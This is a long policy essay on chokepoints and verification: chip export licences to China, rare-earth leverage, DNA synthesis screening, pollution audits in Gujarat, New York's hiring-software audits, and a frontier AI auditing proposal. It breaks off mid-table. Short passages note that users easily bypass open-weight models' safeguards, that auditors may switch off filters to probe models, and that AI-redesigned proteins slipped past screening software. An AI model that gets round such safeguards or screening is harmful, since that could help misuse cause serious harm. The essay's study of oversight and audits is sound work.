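The largest potential supply of chips was legal. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licences the Commerce Department had granted for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. By 11 May, the department had approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips in total, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes this year, and more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

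More than 30% of the chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when it received its licences, according to Business Today. BIS was also stricter with some applicants than the total suggests. Alibaba was allowed 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips it wanted.

Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. None had arrived by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. It stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

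China caused much of the delay by restricting imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to $4,000 per chip, about a tenth of the price of a B300. Either the stock is smaller than reported or most of it had not yet counted as a sale. In either case, China's import policy has kept out many chips that the United States was willing to sell.

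### China's rare-earth controls

China also has a chokepoint. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals, and makes about 90% of the strong magnets that contain them. Electric motors, missiles and wind turbines need these magnets. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for the magnets. Within weeks, some carmakers had to halt production lines.

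The tariffs provoked this more than the chip controls did, but chips became part of the settlement. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip that summer, Lutnick said this was necessary to restart China's shipments of the materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Without magnets a factory can stop within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows an AI industry over years. In a confrontation, the side that can do damage quickly has an advantage, even if the other side can do more harm in the end.

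In October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The claim resembled the US foreign direct product rule, with China as the supplier. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government suspended its newest measure for a year.

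Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later. The timing doesn't prove that rare earths were the reason, since officials also argued that sales would slow Huawei. The threat also didn't stop the United States from tightening its controls again. The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for further restrictions on older Nvidia chips, so Washington had closed off access through rented chips while still allowing licensed sales.

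### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia mainly argues that the controls create its future competitor. In August 2025 its co-founder Jensen Huang told analysts that China had about half of the world's AI researchers, and that they should build on American technology so that it becomes the global standard. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that he also put the Chinese market at $50 billion, so he has a financial interest in selling there, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia fund Huawei's research by buying its chips instead, and their engineers learn to write software for those chips.

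Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, and its production has nearly doubled since. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a similar case when Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI's figures support their case for the next few years. Huawei lacks memory and advanced machines, so more customers can't raise its output much now.

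Selling more Nvidia chips would slow Huawei only if Beijing let Chinese companies choose freely, which it doesn't. Tom's Hardware reported that when the H200 became available, Chinese regulators considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought domestic chips. The critics' case is stronger over a longer period, because revenue earned today can pay for Chinese memory and for new designs such as the stacked processors that Huawei plans for 2030. By then, the restricted inputs may also be less scarce.

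Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wants stricter controls. It argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models, and that action on both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it too has a commercial interest.

### Published models and the case for resilience

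Chip controls can make a model harder to train, but they can't recall a published model, because anyone can copy the file of trained weights. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but the model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H200s. That server's aggregate TPP is about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

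Chips still limit how many people can use a model at once, so the controls still constrain large companies and states to some extent. They do very little to constrain a small group that needs only one working copy. The developer can't cut off such a group either. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's tests, users can easily bypass an open-weight model's safeguards because nobody controls access to the model. Singh reports that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models, but the files would remain on the internet.

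*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a broader objection on this weakness. They use "non-proliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on hardware. They think such policies can't hold for long because knowledge of how to train models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also think non-proliferation makes societies more fragile, because a defence that relies on keeping a model scarce fails as soon as one copy leaks. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks would occur. For example, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, and email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

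The objection seems right about misuse by small groups. It is weaker against controls meant to limit a rival state's total computing power, which one leaked model does not replace. Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a delay has some value if somebody uses it to prepare, because resilience takes time to build. If open-weight models reach a dangerous level of hacking skill four to seven months after the best closed ones, defenders have those months to repair their systems, though AISI warns that the period is getting shorter.

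Participants in the American debate have said little about how much delay would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking Washington supporters of stricter controls how large a lead over China the United States needed before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer.

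## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A genetic sequence, like a published AI model, is a file that anyone can copy, and scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses. But a sequence does nothing until someone turns it into physical DNA, and many laboratories pay a specialist company to do that. The customer sends the company the sequence, and the company builds the molecule and mails it back. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this step the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

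DNA synthesis is a much less concentrated chokepoint than ASML's in chip-making, since companies in many countries make DNA. About 34% of them are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Chip controls are meant to keep a product from a whole country, while DNA screening is meant to stop only the very few orders that could help someone cause an epidemic. To do this, a company has to question its own customers and sometimes turn down sales.

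### How a company screens an order

A company that sells synthetic DNA checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible reason to buy it. Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a trained reviewer examines the order and may ask the customer what it is for. The company then makes the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities.

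A human reviewer is necessary because most matches come from legitimate orders. Dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of the dangerous ones. A sequence that is routine in an order from a well-known vaccine laboratory can be alarming in one from a stranger, so the software can't judge the order alone.

### Industry rules and the cost of false alarms

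Companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to firms such as Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, which tested an early screening program. The program checked orders against its own database of regulated pathogens and toxins, so the company didn't have to send customers' confidential sequences to anyone else. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* placed a test order and found that many companies screened only sometimes or not at all. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before an incident led legislators to act in haste. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

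The main obstacle was the cost of having a biologist review flagged orders. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Reviewing those 1,000 harmless orders at an hour each would take one skilled biologist about six months. If ten other orders deserve suspicion and the software catches them all, the biologist sees 100 false alarms for every real one. The company could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more suspicious orders.

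A large company can afford one biologist, but a competitor that chooses not to screen saves the salary and can deliver those 1,000 orders without delay. The screening company's disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the biologist's time does not. If DNA prices halve, the same 1,000 reviews take up twice the share of the company's revenue.

This pressure nearly lowered the standard in 2009. An association founded by German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine the closest match for each order. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, then announced a rival scheme in which software alone would check orders against a fixed list that the companies would update. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and by September the two had withdrawn it. In November they joined three other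 companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a shared protocol for checking both sequences and customers. The members updated the protocol in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

The IGSC cannot compel anyone to join. Gammack, who heads a company that screens, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says that providers that skip screening may win the order, and that sooner or later one of them will put the money first. Screening makes everyone safer, including the companies that don't do it, but only those that screen pay for it. A voluntary scheme also tends to push the worst orders towards the companies least likely to notice them, since a customer refused by one company can try another.

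Companies have some selfish reasons to screen. One that supplied the DNA for an attack could face ruinous liability, and the scandal would hurt the whole industry. These reasons matter most to large companies with a reputation to lose. This is consistent with what Mehta and Hopkins report, that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The voluntary scheme therefore achieved a good deal, but it left gaps that a malicious buyer would look for.

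DNA manufacturers ask for regulation, which few industries do, because a legal duty to screen would make their competitors pay for screening too. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would protect American firms, because companies unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. This argument is sound but incomplete. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly written rule could entrench the large ones.

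### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested that the government give research money only to scientists who buy from companies that meet them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could revise it as the science changed and wouldn't need a new regulatory apparatus. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in 2010, asking companies to check their customers and compare orders with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. It was the first such guidance from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In 2023 the department revised it and addressed it to users of synthetic DNA as well as providers.

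The government took up the funding idea in April 2024, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance; Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, is a statement to customers from the company's quality department.

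*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed organism. Both changes would catch more sequences of concern, but short sequences are more likely to match something by chance, so reviewers would face more false alarms.

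Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, companies had to guess which rules would apply, and those that had spent money preparing for the 2024 framework had little assurance that it was well spent. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out on 2 October 2026 that the stricter standard was due in eleven days and that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance on how to meet it. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had urged the administration to work with Congress on putting the funding requirement into law, which would have made it harder to reverse.

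The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main provisions. Grant-holders must buy from certified suppliers, which have to

- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified,
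- verify their customers and report flagged orders, and
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks, which is much better than taking a company's word. A grant-holder that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board suggested the idea.

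The policy still binds only buyers who take federal money. About a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no duty to screen, and even a certified supplier may legally skip screening for private orders. Like its predecessor, the policy is an executive measure that the next president can change.

Only Congress can close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are sponsoring a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A second bill is before the House, but neither had become law by mid-November. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)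 introduces an open letter supporting such a law. Its signatories include leading DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, which Suleyman runs. The manufacturers' support carries more weight than the AI companies', because the manufacturers would bear most of the cost.

Other governments are no further ahead. The United Kingdom's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go further than any US rule. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. National authorities would audit these businesses, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

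### What weakens the chokepoint

A malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier, so companies outside the scheme matter more than their market share suggests. China has no national screening rules, although two of its major manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders. The US government has some influence abroad because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could reach about half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the US. But that would require a law covering the whole American market, and the current policy covers only the part that depends on federal grants.

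Even optimists about screening don't expect every supplier to do it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe what Sentinel Bio, which funds work on this problem, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. That could still leave up to a fifth of suppliers selling without proper checks, so they also want governments and companies to avoid disclosing information that would help a malicious buyer identify those suppliers.

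Benchtop machines, the kind that Suleyman's professor imagined in a garage, let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. In The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*, one manufacturer announces that it will now sell its machine through distributors in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The machine makes short strands of DNA within hours, and the company advertises it as a way to avoid depending on distant suppliers. This benefits a researcher in Bogotá, but it also removes the supplier that would have checked the order.

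The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This could work well because there are fewer manufacturers to supervise than users. But the rule does not apply to machines already in laboratories. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that many of these remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

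Artificial intelligence creates a different problem, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss an AI-designed protein that resembles none of them. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found in computer tests that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins, although they did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The software's makers sent out fixes before the study appeared, but these help only if suppliers install them. Someone will also have to pay for the next round of fixes, which adds to the costs a company can avoid by not screening.

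Judging a sequence by what it does would be a more lasting solution. Companies were already debating in 2009 whether to try to work out the function of the genes they sold, and the second stage of the 2024 framework would have required a version of this. Working out function is much harder than comparing a sequence with a list, and harder still for designs with no counterpart in nature. Under the new policy, NIST must write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 also quotes, thinks the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

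Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, partly because a person can obtain a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any pandemic, deliberate or not.

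## Audits of factories in Gujarat and hiring software in New York

Under the 2024 US framework for DNA screening, suppliers vouched for their own compliance, so customers could hardly tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Many safety rules have the same weakness, and audits are meant to fix it by sending someone to check. Audits can also help honest companies, because without a check, customers have little more reason to trust a true claim than a false one.

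It matters who conducts an audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself, as when a DNA supplier's quality department reviews the company's screening records. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier. For example, a university might send its biosafety officer to the DNA company before placing an order. In a third-party audit, an outsider examines the company. The outsider should be free to report bad news, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

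### The auditor's conflict of interest

An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Even without bribes, strict auditors will gradually lose business to lenient ones if companies shop around. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that auditors are also normally hired by the companies they audit in financial accounting, food safety, environmental certification and the carbon-offset market.

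They also cite evidence from credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency in 2011. The internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors) more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

Governments have mostly not changed the arrangement. In 2002 the United States created a body to supervise the auditors of public companies, but it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had urged it to. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one in India.

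### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has had third-party pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing. A factory with high pollution potential hires a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, samples its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure.

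A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The Board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners then sued to abolish the scheme because the Board wasn't following up on the reports, but they lost.

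Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to redesign the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. The remaining plants kept the old system. For the plants in the new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace him.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever he reported.
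- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. For both groups, the researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what came out of the chimneys and drains.

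### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter (fine dust and soot). The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with just 19% of the colleges' readings. This difference suggests that the cluster did not come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law required. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure, even when an accurate reading would have shown that the plant was well within it.

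Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was about 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the colleges' measurements. The reforms reduced this gap by about 80%, to around 5 points. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still in the range just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

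Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, it was 203 milligrams per litre, so the fall would be about 43 milligrams. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut that much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

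Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the Board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. This also makes the average reduction sensitive to a few plants in the old system with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The reduction was clear for water pollution but uncertain for air pollution.

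More truthful reports could change the plants' behaviour because the Board tended to act on evidence. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. If the Board had been powerless, an honest report would have given a factory owner no reason to spend money on filters.

### Which reform did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test them separately.

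Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the samples added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was 21,000 above the old average. A typical auditor would have made more money by keeping the higher fee and inventing the figures, so the risk of detection probably mattered. The accuracy bonus may also have helped, since reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, though.

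Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work. An assigned auditor who was paid too little couldn't afford to take the samples. The argument is persuasive, and it is a reason for governments to be wary of adopting only the cheapest part.

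### New York's law on hiring software

Many employers use software that scores or ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else, so the case for an outside check is as strong as it is for factory pollution. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* became law without the mayor's signature and took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction other than New York City had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

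The law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached. The employer must then obtain an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the software. An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the software and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, as Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains.

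But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who does not need the city's approval. In this respect the New York law is weaker than Gujarat's old system, which at least certified auditors and made plants change them.

### The impact ratio

The audit has to report one main statistic for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

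If the software advances 30% of one group and 40% of another, the first group's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

Some software scores applicants without selecting any. The audit then compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, which may be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means parity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of mismatch between the statistics and how employers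 use the software as one of the main defects of the published audits.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. This is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal ratios below 0.8. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

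The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software scores 0.4 can publish the score and keep using the software, although doing so may violate other laws against discrimination. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or test whether the software predicts job performance. Software that rejected applicants at random would score close to 1, given enough applicants, without predicting their performance at all.

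Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave access to the software, the choice of evidence and its interpretation largely to the auditor. Most employers lease their software from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of the system. The law imposes no duties on the vendor, which may be outside the city's jurisdiction.

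### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it doesn't represent every employer in the city. Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job open in the city at the time.

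The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software. Others may use it but have decided that it doesn't influence their decisions enough for the law to apply. Two companies could use the same program on the same kind of applicant and have different legal duties because one says its managers give more weight to the interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

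The published audits were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

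Auditors in Gujarat reported good results that were false, whereas the figures published in New York may well be true, but employers can withhold bad ones. They have a strong reason to, because anyone who wants to sue a company can use a low ratio on its website as evidence. The fine for not complying is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to risk the fine.

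Later searches found more audits, but they were still rare. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, so only people who had saved the old audits could compare them.

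### The state's review and the city's response

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. But a job applicant may not know that software scored her, let alone that it scored women lower than men, whereas a customer overcharged by a restaurant can see the bill. When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints.

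In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review describing the department's first two years of enforcement as "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

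The department accepted most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their software. The demonstrations could matter most, because officials would see more than the employer's own summary.

The department has since become larger and more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450. In September 2026 its new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month the department also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. DoorDash must help set up a system for workers to send details of their trips directly to the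 department, so officials will no longer depend on the company's account. In October the department proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology.

Staff and expertise should help with the failures the Comptroller found, but they don't change who chooses the auditor, who decides whether the law applies, or what happens when an audit shows a low ratio.

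### Would Gujarat's reforms work in New York?

If the city assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, employers could no longer shop for a lenient one. But the reform would do nothing about employers that never order an audit. In Gujarat, too, around 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change this. Still, the Board could classify a plant by what it made and how much waste water it discharged, which an inspector can establish. Whether New York's law covers a piece of software depends on how much weight a manager gives to its scores. A law that covered all software that scores applicants would be much easier to enforce, although it would burden some employers whose managers barely look at the scores.

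Repeat measurements would be harder in New York. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Checking a bias audit would require the applicants' records and perhaps access to the vendor's system. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems just by reviewing what companies had published, so the city could do much better at little cost. But officials can't tell from a published summary whether its numbers are true.

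If the law set a minimum ratio, a bad audit would have consequences, but auditors would also have a reason to cheat. Gujarat's auditors clustered their figures just inside the legal limits, and a minimum of 0.8 would probably lead to a cluster of ratios at 0.81. New York should therefore adopt a minimum only if it also changes how employers choose auditors and has someone check the auditors' work. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That rule penalises the discrimination itself, but enforcing it still depends on someone discovering the discrimination.

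Larger fines for unpublished audits would give employers less reason to stay silent, and so would a safe harbour that legally protected employers who publish a bad result and fix the software. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered one. A safe harbour would probably lead to more published audits, but it could also make it harder for applicants to win compensation if the software had already treated them unfairly.

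## Independent audits of AI developers

New York's bias audits examine software that does one job. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many systems, including some they never release, so someone has to decide what to measure before an auditor can start.

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and a large group of co-authors. It calls for outsiders with access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and to judge their systems and practices against set standards. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, so they could gain from a larger market for audits.

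### What an auditor can examine

Brundage and colleagues divide a developer into three parts. The first is its models and the safeguards around them, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The second is its computing hardware and what the company uses it for. The third is governance, which covers who decides to release a model, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners.

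Some advocates of independent audits want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The chatbot can also become riskier a day after the audit if the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Auditors who find the public website secure still know little about whether thieves could copy the model's weights from the training cluster. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

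The depth of an audit depends on the auditors' access to the model. With black-box access, they send it questions and read the answers. They learn more if the company lets them switch off the filters, because they can then see what the model would do for a user who got past those filters. With white-box access, they can inspect the weights and the calculations inside the model, and perhaps retrain it to see how easily it loses its good behaviour. Gray-box access is between the two.

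The rest of the evidence comes from records and staff. An auditor can read incident reports and meeting minutes, then ask staff whether the company follows its written procedures. An auditor can also add up how the company used its chips, much as an accountant reconciles a bank statement. If a large block of computing time is unexplained, the company may have trained a model it didn't disclose, or it may not know what its staff are doing.

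### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
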